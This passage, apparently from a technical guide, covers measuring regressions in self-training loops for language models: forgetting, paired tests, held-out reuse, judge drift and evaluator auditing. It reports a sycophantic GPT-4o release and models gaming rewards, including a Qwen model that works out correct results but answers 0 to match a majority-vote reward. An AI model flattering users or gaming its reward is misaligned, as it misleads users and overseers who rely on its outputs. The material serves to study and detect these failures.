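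They compared three ways of training on these answers. Iterative supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct answers. Iterative DPO trains it on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The combined method alternates between the two. The table shows pass@1 for one of the models, Mistral-7B, after the first round and after each method's best round.

| Task | Round 1 | Fine-tuning | DPO | Alternating |
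|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Across all three models, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 12.3 points, and scores tended to level off or fall after four or five rounds. The MATH gains are less certain than the others because a chart and the table are inconsistent in the version that Wu, Li and Liu (2025) published at the ICLR conference. Mistral's gain from fine-tuning is 1.5 points in the chart, but the table implies 3.8.

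Wu, Li and Liu measured the variety of answers by distinct word sequences, the distance between embeddings and, for GSM8K, the share of distinct equations in the solutions. Each measure declined under all three methods, among both correct and wrong answers.

In the out-of-distribution test, the Mistral models trained on GSM8K attempted algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell under fine-tuning and the alternating method but rose under DPO. The paper shows the changes in variety and algebra accuracy only in charts, so their direction is clearer than their size.

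They also calculated a "group disparity", the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels divided by accuracy on the easiest. It grew under all three methods, and Wu, Li and Liu conclude that DPO improved accuracy on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The disparity alone isn't enough to show this, because it can grow while accuracy improves on both levels. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the disparity grows from 0.75 to 0.80. Developers learn more from the accuracy on each level.

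The finding did not fully hold when they applied the alternating method to the much larger LLaMA-2-70B. Variety fell as before, but accuracy on the algebra problems rose. They suggest that larger models transfer new skills to other problems more easily. However, they trained this model with LoRA, a lighter method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and this may also have protected its other abilities.

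Later research gives stronger evidence for the loss of variety than for the loss of out-of-distribution accuracy. In the pass@k experiments described earlier, Yue and colleagues found a similar narrowing under reinforcement learning. But Zhao and colleagues' model improved at mathematics after self-play training only on code, so gains on one task do not have to reduce performance on others.

### Which training methods forget less

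Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. Two papers from 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes less of it than supervised fine-tuning. Both attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current version of the model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average change on the other tasks, on competition maths and on the two safety tests. Some models learned from a larger model's answers, some from the starting model's own correct answers (one round of generating, filtering and training), and some through reinforcement learning.

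Reinforcement learning improved the target task with no noticeable decline on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers produced a similar gain but a much larger decline, and fine-tuning on a larger model's answers could cause an even larger decline. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short of the same target score, even with more passes through the data.

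This result is surprising because the two methods that use the model's own answers have almost the same target. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is

π*(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_0 is the starting model, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.05, a value used in the experiments, each correct answer gains a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, over a wrong one. Nearly all the probability therefore goes to correct answers, in the proportions in which the starting model wrote them. The filtering formula from the beginning of this subject gives the same result, so the difference must lie in how each method approaches the target.

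Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which is large when the model π gives too little probability to answers in the target π*. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which is large when the model writes answers that are very unlikely under the target. Chen, Razin and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model is a single bell curve, it has to move away from the old curve to fit the new one. Its overlap with the old curve falls by 0.64 under the fine-tuning objective and by 0.70 under the reinforcement learning objective.

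If the model has two curves, reinforcement learning can move one to the new task and leave the other almost unchanged, while fine-tuning reduces the overlap with the old task by 0.12. They argue that a language model is more like this two-curve case. The simulation gives an intuition for the result, but two curves on a line are much simpler than a network with billions of weights.

In their other experiments, removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Models forgot substantially less during fine-tuning when they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A self-training loop should therefore use short rounds, because generated answers become outdated as the model changes.

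Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on maths, science questions or software tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the new skill improved, scores on the six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level under reinforcement learning but fell under fine-tuning, most sharply in the maths experiment.

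The researchers also found that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting consistently, while the size of the weight changes did not. The divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image experiment. In that experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even label counted as correct for an image of an even digit. When the researchers chose the correct labels that kept the network closest to its starting point, it forgot less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that forgetting depends more on the training answers than on the algorithm.

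Developers can measure this divergence every round with prompts from the target task, which takes less compute than running a large battery of tests. If it rises suddenly, they have reason to run the full battery early. Measuring divergence cannot replace the battery, because more than a quarter of the variation remains unexplained and developers cannot tell from a single number which ability is at risk.

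On-policy training may also partly explain why DPO did better than fine-tuning on the algebra problems in Wu, Li and Liu's experiments. For Mistral, they ran three passes per round for fine-tuning and one for DPO, so the fine-tuning data had longer to become outdated. The learning rate for fine-tuning was also ten times as high, which could have caused the difference by itself.

Both 2025 papers used fairly small models and briefly trained each on one task, so they do not show how much a model forgets over dozens of rounds of reinforcement learning. A model that keeps its unrelated abilities can still produce a narrower range of outputs on the target task.

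### Telling a decline from chance

Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly and the new version 780. If a developer treats the scores as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 · 0.20/1000 + 0.78 · 0.22/1000) ≈ 1.8 points

and z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 1.1. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 27% of the time, so the result looks like noise.

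However, both versions answered the same items. Suppose they both got 760 right and 180 wrong, and the new version lost 40 items that the old one had solved and gained 20 that it had not. Only these 60 changed items carry information about which version is better. If the two were equally good, a change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's test uses this fact:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

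A difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The unpaired test gives a different result because it allows for the noise expected between independent versions, which would differ on about 332 items with these scores.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prefer paired tests for machine learning competitions for the same reason, since strong entries tend to fail on the same items. They use the paired t-test:

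t = √n · mean(d) / std(d)

where d is the difference between the two versions' scores on an item. It also gives about 2.6 here. Unlike McNemar's test, it works with partial credit, or when a developer samples several answers per item and averages them.

A paired test compares two particular versions, so it does not show that the training method causes a decline. Showing that requires repeated runs with different random seeds, because another run might end differently.

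If each of the 20 tests in a suite has a 5% chance of reporting a decline when nothing has changed, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests is allowed a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. This keeps the overall chance at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. When Blum and Hardt applied the correction to a photo-rating competition, only two of the entries ranked second to tenth differed significantly from the winner.

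The correction also makes real declines harder to detect. The two-point decline above would no longer be significant, even with a one-sided test. If the true decline is two points and 6% of items change, a test at the 0.25% level detects it only about 41% of the time.

An alternative is to test at the 5% level and then repeat only the failed tests, each on 1,000 new items. A test of an unchanged ability fails both times in 0.25% of cases, the same rate as under the correction, but this approach detects the two-point decline about 68% of the time.

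The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover rounds as well as tests. If false alarms are independent across rounds, a suite with a 5% chance of a false alarm per round has about a 40% chance of at least one in ten rounds.

**Tolerances.** A statistically significant decline may still be too small to matter. If the test had 100,000 items and 6% of them still changed, a decline of 0.2 points would also give a z of 2.6. Developers should therefore decide in advance how large a decline they can accept. In the 1,000-item example, the 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the tolerance is one point, the test is inconclusive because the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable declines.

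For a minor ability, developers might accept the new version unless the whole confidence interval for the drop in score lies above the tolerance. For safety behaviour, it makes more sense to require the whole interval to lie below the tolerance, so that a harmful change isn't accepted just because the test was small or noisy. This stricter rule requires many more test items. If 6% of answers switch between right and wrong at random, a developer needs about 4,700 items to have an 80% chance of showing that a model whose ability hasn't changed has lost less than one point.

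### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out score is unbiased only if nobody has used it to choose the model. Suppose a training loop saves 20 checkpoints, or intermediate versions of the model, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On a 1,000-item test, each score has a standard error of 1.26 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so a checkpoint chosen for having the highest score will appear to be about 82.4% accurate.

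Checkpoints from the same run share many of their mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If each pair differs on 6% of the items, the inflation is about one point. That still distorts later comparisons, because an equally good successor that scores 80% will seem worse.

Wu, Li and Liu's table shows the best round as measured on the test items, which biases the scores upward. Mistral's 0.6-point gain from fine-tuning on MBPP amounts to three programs out of 500. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of items and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

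Reuse can cause larger errors when each decision depends on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set but 50% on fresh data. A developer who adjusts the filter or the reward after each test score does something similar, though more slowly.

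### The Ladder and Thresholdout

Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits what each test result reveals. It reports a new score only if that score beats the best so far by more than a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. The developer therefore can't see small chance improvements and tune the model to them. One version sets the margin at std(d)/√n, which is about 0.8 points in the 1,000-item example.

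To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that get at least half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guesses score well on the leaderboard items but no better than chance on others. With ordinary reporting, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times as large after 1,000 submissions as after 10. The Ladder's theoretical limit on the error rises by about 13% over the same range.

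Such attacks are a worst case. On 1,785 real submissions to the photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, and there was little overfitting to correct. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that people who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best already follow the Ladder's rule.

The Ladder suits the target task but is unsafe as a regression test, because if a new version is worse, the Ladder reports the previous best score and hides the decline.

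Dwork and colleagues propose a method, Thresholdout, that can report declines. For each question about a model's score, it works as follows.

1. Calculate the score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, report the training score.
3. If they differ by more, report the held-out score with noise added and deduct one from a fixed budget.
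4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout used a threshold of 4 points and stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. Its reports could still be wrong by up to about 4 points, which is too imprecise to detect a two-point decline. The settings were also looser than the mathematical guarantee requires.

A self-training loop would need to change the first step. Models usually score higher on problems they have trained on, so the gap could exceed the threshold every round and quickly use up the budget. Developers could replace the training set with a second set of test items that they can inspect freely. The guarantee still holds because it does not depend on where the first estimate comes from.

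A simpler method from the same paper, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and limits the number of failures. A developer could ask whether accuracy has fallen below 78%, with a limit of two failures. By round 20, there are only 191 possible patterns for the 19 earlier answers, compared with 524,288 without the limit. The chance that the held-out score is misleading is therefore at most 191 times as high as for a model chosen in advance. With 5,000 items, the chance of an error above 3 percentage points stays below 5%. This calculation assumes that the held-out answers influence the loop in no other way.

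Sharing a test set between several training runs makes it unreliable sooner. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant holds M accounts, the Ladder needs a number of test items roughly proportional to M/ε³, where ε is the acceptable error. By this estimate, ten parallel runs that pool their results need about ten times as many items as one run, and halving the acceptable error takes eight times as many.

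### Leaked, saturated and refreshed items

Test items can enter the training data even if nobody copies them there. A model that saw a public benchmark before the loop began may write one of its problems from memory, and that problem is then added to the training data as if it were new. The risk is especially high in self-play, where the model writes all the problems. If 50 of 1,000 test items leak in this way and accuracy on them rises from 80% to 100%, the total score rises by one point, which is enough to hide a one-point decline on the other items.

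Developers can compare each round's generated data with the test items before training and remove the matches. They should compare solution methods as well as wording, as R-Diverse does for duplicates. If some test items have already leaked, developers can report the score with and without those items.

A saturated test, on which the model gets almost everything right, is also poor at detecting decline. In a standard logistic model of test results, a loss of ability that lowers accuracy on medium items from 50% to 38% lowers it on easy items only from 98% to 96.7%. With 1,000 items of each kind, the drop is about eight times the standard error of a single score on the medium items, but only about three times on the easy ones. Very hard items also detect decline poorly, because a model that already fails them can't score much lower. Easy items are still useful for testing basic abilities that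 should never fail.

When developers choose items of medium difficulty, they should not use the same answers to choose the items and to set the baseline. Suppose they keep only the items that the starting model solved in one attempt, and some of these have a true success rate of 50%. The baseline on those items would be 100%, but the same model would score about 50% on a second attempt and appear to have declined sharply.

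Fixed items make it easy to compare every version with the first, but they become less informative with repeated use and may leak into the training data. Fresh items avoid both problems but vary in difficulty, so a lower score may only mean that the new set is harder. Developers can solve this by saving the old models and running them on the fresh items too. This requires extra computing, but the paired test then works as before. A practical suite might include a fixed core for long-term comparison, fresh items each round, and a reserved set for rare checks.

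### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

Even careful statistics cannot detect a change in behaviour that no test measures. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

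OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

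The update went through four kinds of review before its release. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Expert staff tried the model by hand, and an A/B test compared it with the existing version among a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

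The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward. It relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on it. Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called that the wrong decision.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has not published how much sycophancy increased or how much each change contributed, so its explanation of the cause remains an early assessment.

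OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a release, even when the evidence comes from hands-on testing. One way to test for sycophancy is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the model changes a correct answer to agree with the user. The questions can come from any set with known answers, and the same paired statistics apply.

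## How the evaluator's agreement with trusted labels changes

The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update rewarded something different from what OpenAI wanted. Any self-training loop carries the same risk, because the model learns whatever the evaluator accepts. To measure it, developers have people label a sample of outputs and compare those labels with the evaluator's decisions. They have to repeat the comparison every round, since agreement can fall even if the evaluator doesn't change.

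### Raw agreement, kappa and accepted errors

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the evaluator and the human give the same verdict. It can stay level while the evaluator gets much worse. In the following example, a judge and a human reviewer each pass or fail the same 200 answers, and a "bad" item is one that the human fails.

| | Round 1 | Later round |
|---|---|---|
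| Both pass the item | 120 | 150 |
| Both fail it | 40 | 10 |
| Only the judge passes it | 30 | 30 |
| Only the human passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Share of bad items that the judge accepts | 43% | 75% |
| Share of accepted items that are bad | 20% | 17% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

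Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. In round 1, the judge passes 75% of items and the human 65%, so p_e = 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.575, and kappa is 0.225/0.425, or 0.53. In the later round, the pass rates are 90% and 80%, so p_e = 0.74, and kappa is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23.

The improvement in the last row of the table comes from the model rather than the judge. Good answers made up 65% of the model's output in round 1 and 80% in the later round, and the judge's filter raised those shares to 80% and 83%. In the filtering formula, the judge multiplied the odds of a good answer by 2.15 in round 1 but only by 1.25 later, so it contributes much less to the next model.

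A fall in kappa can warn that the judge has become worse, but kappa also depends on how common bad items are. If the judge kept its round 1 error rates while the model improved until 95% of its answers were good, kappa would fall from 0.53 to 0.33. With 80% good answers, the same error rates would give a kappa of 0.52, so the fall to 0.23 in the example reflects a worse judge.

A loop should therefore track the share of bad items that the evaluator accepts, the share of good items that it rejects, and the human pass rate. These three numbers determine all the others in the table. The acceptance rate for bad items matters most, because it shows how easily errors enter the training data. With 70 bad items in round 1 and 40 later, the 95% confidence intervals for this rate are about 32% to 55% and 60% to 86%, far enough apart to show a real change. This rate is also the hardest of the three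 to estimate for a good model, because there are few bad items to measure it on. If 95% of answers were good, a sample of 200 would contain only about ten bad ones.

### Why agreement falls

Agreement can fall for four reasons, and each calls for a different repair:

- The evaluator is the model in training, so its standard changes with every update.
- A fixed evaluator meets outputs unlike those on which developers validated it, and training has favoured some of them because they exploit its errors.
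- Somebody alters the evaluator's version or prompt.
- The human standard moves.

**A fixed evaluator under selection.** Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct and a judge accepts 90% of those. Another 38% contain ordinary mistakes, which the judge accepts 30% of the time. The last 2% are wrong in a way that the judge never notices, so it accepts all of them. If the model fits the accepted answers perfectly each round, the filtering formula gives these results:

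| Rounds completed | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | Bad answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 67% | 34% |
| 5 | 94% | 90% | 97% |
| 10 | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| 20 | 78% | 92% | 100% |
| 30 | 56% | 94% | 100% |

The judge's verdict on any given kind of answer stays the same during training, but it accepts a growing share of the bad answers because training removes the mistakes it can detect and leaves the rest. After about five rounds, accuracy starts to fall while the judge's scores continue to improve.

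Researchers call this pattern reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022, using a learned reward model as the training target and a second reward model as a substitute for human judgement. As optimisation continued, the second model's score rose and then fell. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), connects such results to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law covers several mechanisms, including two that apply here. Selecting the highest-scoring items favours those that the evaluator overrates, and strong optimisation leads the model to produce kinds of output on which nobody checked the evaluator. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the symptom alone does not show which mechanism caused it.

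Agreement can also fall without any optimisation, because the cases change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) simulated this with streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping chats. People had scored the turns from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After turn 214, the mix of human scores in each stream changed abruptly. The researchers also revised the judge's prompt at intervals, using the human scores up to that point.

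In one type of stream, Kleinkop and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the scoring rubric of a judge based on GPT-5.4-nano. Just before the cases changed, the judge's typical error was 0.37 points, 58% lower than with the original prompt. Just after, it was 0.66 points, 12% higher than with the original prompt. These percentages imply that the original prompt's error fell when the cases changed, so the new cases were easier for the untuned judge but harder for the tuned one. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect, but did not test directly, that the revisions had fitted the judge too closely to the earlier cases. After further revisions, the tuned judge's error was again lower than the untuned judge's, by 25%.

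**Changes to the version or prompt.** The same experiment shows that a new prompt can improve a judge's agreement with trusted labels on current cases while reducing it on others. An update to the underlying model can do the same without any visible change in the loop. Developers should keep the exact model version and prompt fixed, and validate the evaluator again if either changes. An anchor set helps detect unannounced changes, as the next section explains.

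Trusted labels come from people, whose judgements also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. In each session, participants saw six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. They were not told that the human-written idea was the same both times.

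Ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that every participant gave the same score twice. On the ten-point scale, one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from this noise. The average rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. Despite its title, the study gives only weak evidence that the average standard moved, though it gives good evidence that individual ratings are unstable.

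Between the sessions, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the repeated idea's score rose by more than that. After they corrected for that rise, the difference was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the gains from tuning were temporary. Because the interval includes a moderate lasting gain, the safer conclusion is that the raw 0.29-point improvement is not evidence of progress.

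Noise in human labels also makes an evaluator look worse than it is. Suppose 160 of 200 answers are good, and a reviewer mislabels 10% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The reviewer fails 52 answers, 16 of which are actually good. A perfect evaluator would pass those 16, so it would seem to accept 31% of bad answers. A second reviewer can settle the disagreements, but should also check some answers on which the evaluator and the first reviewer agree, because re-checking only the disagreements can raise measured agreement but never lower it.

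### Pseudo-label accuracy over rounds

When a model trains in a loop without trusted answers, it supplies its own labels, so the accuracy of those labels shows how well the evaluator is working. This accuracy rose in some recent experiments and fell in others, mainly because the experiments measured it on different problems.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, had a model write 1,000 problems per round and answer each one 16 times. The loop kept problems on which the answers disagreed moderately. Instead of a majority vote, it used a counterfactual check:

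1. Take the two most common answers to the problem.
2. Give the model a solution that reached one of them, tell it to assume that the solution is wrong, and have it solve the problem again. Do the same for the other answer.
3. If both new solutions reach the same answer, use it as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, discard the problem.

In the divisor problem, where the vote chose 23, the check returns the correct 24 if the model corrects its omission of 360 in both attempts. If the model repeats the mistake both times, the check confirms 23. The check can therefore overturn a wrong majority, but it still relies on the same model's knowledge.

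Gao, Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Round | Majority vote | Counterfactual check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00% | 72.27% |
| 2 | 62.32% | 74.97% |
| 3 | 44.53% | 64.53% |
| 4 | 43.28% | 61.04% |
| 5 | 35.06% | 50.91% |

The reference answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so the table measures agreement with that model, not accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 may make more mistakes on the later, harder problems. The check discards problems on which its two attempts disagree, so part of its lead may come from dropping the hardest cases.

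The check helped raise the model's average benchmark score from 45.7 to 48.5 in the best round, compared with 46.9 for the version with majority voting. That version also improved on its starting score, so a model can still improve while many of its labels are wrong.

A pseudo-label for an invalid problem can't be right, because the problem has no correct answer. Only 27.6% of R-Zero's filtered fifth-round problems passed the validity check described earlier, so at most about that share of their pseudo-labels could have been right.

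Label accuracy can also rise. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, present a method called EasyRL that starts with trusted labels. They trained a model on 2,000 fairly easy maths problems with known answers, then had it label a fixed pool of 18,000 harder ones. A problem on which two attempts agreed got that answer as its label. For the rest, the model reviewed its own proposed answers, and the loop kept the problems with the least disagreement. Each round labelled problems that the earlier rounds had left over. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were as follows:

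| Round | Accuracy on the whole pool | Accuracy on newly selected problems | Problems newly selected | Their average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 7,844 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 46.0% | 29.5% | 4,289 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 46.5% | 14.1% | 1,055 | 7.4 |

The model in EasyRL became better at labelling the fixed pool of problems. Its accuracy on newly selected problems fell by two thirds, because earlier rounds had already taken the easier ones. EasyRL therefore shows the same decline as AERO when measured on each round's new problems. AERO has no fixed pool, so its results cannot show whether the model became better or worse at labelling a given problem.

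A change in problem difficulty alone can produce a decline as large as AERO's. Suppose a vote is right on 80% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones. If the share of hard problems rises from 20% to 80%, overall accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, even though the vote is as accurate as before on each kind of problem. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy on a fixed set of problems, to see whether the labeller has changed, and on the current training data, to see how many of the labels the model is about to learn from are correct.

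The trusted labels probably protected EasyRL from errors in the pseudo-labels it selected. Each round's training data combined the new pseudo-labels with the 2,000 known answers. That would make about 53%, 52% and 70% of the labels correct in the three rounds, even though 86% of the new ones in round 3 were wrong. The model's average maths score rose from 45.3 after the first round to 50.6 after the third. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller model for five rounds, its score levelled off at 40.3 in round 3 and was 39.5 in round 5. They attribute this to accumulating label errors.

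EasyRL's selection rule also lets in more errors than it needs to. Among problems without full agreement, it takes the 30% with the least disagreement in each round, however poor those labels are. In a test with the smaller model, requiring four matching attempts instead of two lowered label accuracy from 31.9% to 28.2%. Fewer problems met the stricter requirement, so more of the data came from the 30% quota. With a minimum standard for agreement, the loop could select fewer problems, or none, when the remaining ones are too hard.

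### How majority-vote training collapses

Majority voting is the clearest case of an evaluator that changes with the model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes as rewards in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, much as Zuo and colleagues had, and expected the reward to remain useful as long as the vote was more accurate than a typical single answer. Training reduces that advantage because it makes the answers more alike, and once all samples agree, the vote is no more accurate than a single answer.

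Their later training collapsed, and other researchers have reported similar failures. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that, for a single question, if the reward favours the model's most likely answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1 as training continues, even if the answer is wrong.

A more severe collapse affects all questions at once. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. On a question about the amount of sucrose in a solution and another about the top speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning and then gave 0 as the final answer. All of its samples gave 0, so they matched the majority and earned the full reward.

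The reward favours this behaviour because it depends only on agreement. If a share s of the samples gives the most common answer, the average reward is s. In the divisor problem, honest attempts average 13/32, or 0.41, while answering 0 to everything averages 1. The gain from a constant answer is greatest on hard questions, where honest attempts disagree most. Once the model always gives the same answer, the evaluator accepts every output, including all the bad ones, and its kappa with any human reviewer is zero.

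Developers can detect this failure with little effort by counting how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions. Another warning sign is a reward that approaches its maximum while accuracy on held-out questions stays level or falls. A wrong answer specific to one question, such as 23, is harder to notice, and detecting it requires trusted labels.

Researchers have not settled when training without labels works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace verification. Its review of earlier work lists failures of these rewards, including collapse, reinforcement of the model's existing preferences and loss of the correct answer when the consensus is wrong. It also cites evidence that some reported gains came from spurious rewards or from test questions in the training data. A gain from majority voting is therefore more convincing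 if it appears on new questions and across several model families.

### Good average agreement can still select badly

An evaluator can agree well with trusted scores overall and still prefer the worse answer to each question. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 9 and 8 points, and two answers to a hard question deserve 3 and 2. The evaluator gives the first pair 8 and 9, and the second pair 2 and 3. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones because it scores both answers to the easy question higher than both answers to the hard one. But it ranks the worse answer first in each pair, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring answer to each question would train on the worse one both times.

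*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder form of this problem in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

Choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. It picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The 21% is close to the theoretical prediction of about 27%, which is the correlation within each prompt and would equal the share captured if the scores followed a normal distribution.

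Ties explain part of the weakness. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it tied the two answers in about two thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on the same pairs, and the captured gain rose from 21% to 61%. These pairs included 500 with one deliberately bad answer, which raised the result, and direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four answers. Developers who select answers this way should measure agreement within each question and count the ties.

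Landesberg tested a single selection with a fixed judge, so the results do not show what happens after repeated training. They are still relevant to training loops such as the one for Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, which learns from the best and worst of four answers.

### Agreement among judges

Developers often use several judges and trust the result when they agree. The argument for this resembles the standard one for majority voting. If N voters are each right with probability p and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability

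Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over all k greater than N/2

as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out for repeated samples from a model. For p above one half, this approaches 1 as N grows. With p = 0.8, three voters are right 90% of the time and five are right 94% of the time.

The benefit of using several judges depends on their errors being independent. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept the same bad answer only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of bad answers have a flaw that none of the judges can detect, and that each judge independently accepts 11% of the rest. Each judge still accepts about 20% of bad answers, but all three accept the same one about 10% of the time, over twelve times as often. Adding more judges that miss the same flaw cannot bring this below 10%.

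Training makes the problem worse because answers that fool every judge always pass the filter. Judges also share known biases. Kleinkop and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour longer or more fluent answers, are influenced by the order in which answers appear, and prefer the output of their own model family. Three versions of one model may therefore agree because they share a preference. Judges from different families, or a judge combined with unit tests, probably share fewer errors, but measuring how many remain requires comparison with trusted labels.

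### Auditing the evaluator

The main remedy is to have people audit new outputs in every round. An old set of labelled items cannot reveal the judge's errors on kinds of answers that the model has only recently started to produce, because it contains no such answers. In the 30-round example, the judge would give the same verdicts on a set from the first round while accepting every bad answer in the latest one. Reviewers should label the new outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Relabelling a few items from earlier rounds can show whether the reviewers' own standards have changed.

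Audits should concentrate on accepted items, since those become training data. Suppose a strict judge accepts 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and the developers can afford 200 human labels. A simple random sample would include only about 20 accepted items. If a fifth of the accepted items are bad, an estimate of that share from 20 labels has a margin of error of about 17 points. If the developers instead label 150 accepted items and 50 rejected ones, the margin for accepted items falls to about 6 points.

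The results then need weighting because the sample no longer represents the full set of outputs. Suppose reviewers find that 30 of the 150 accepted items and 45 of the 50 rejected items are bad.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
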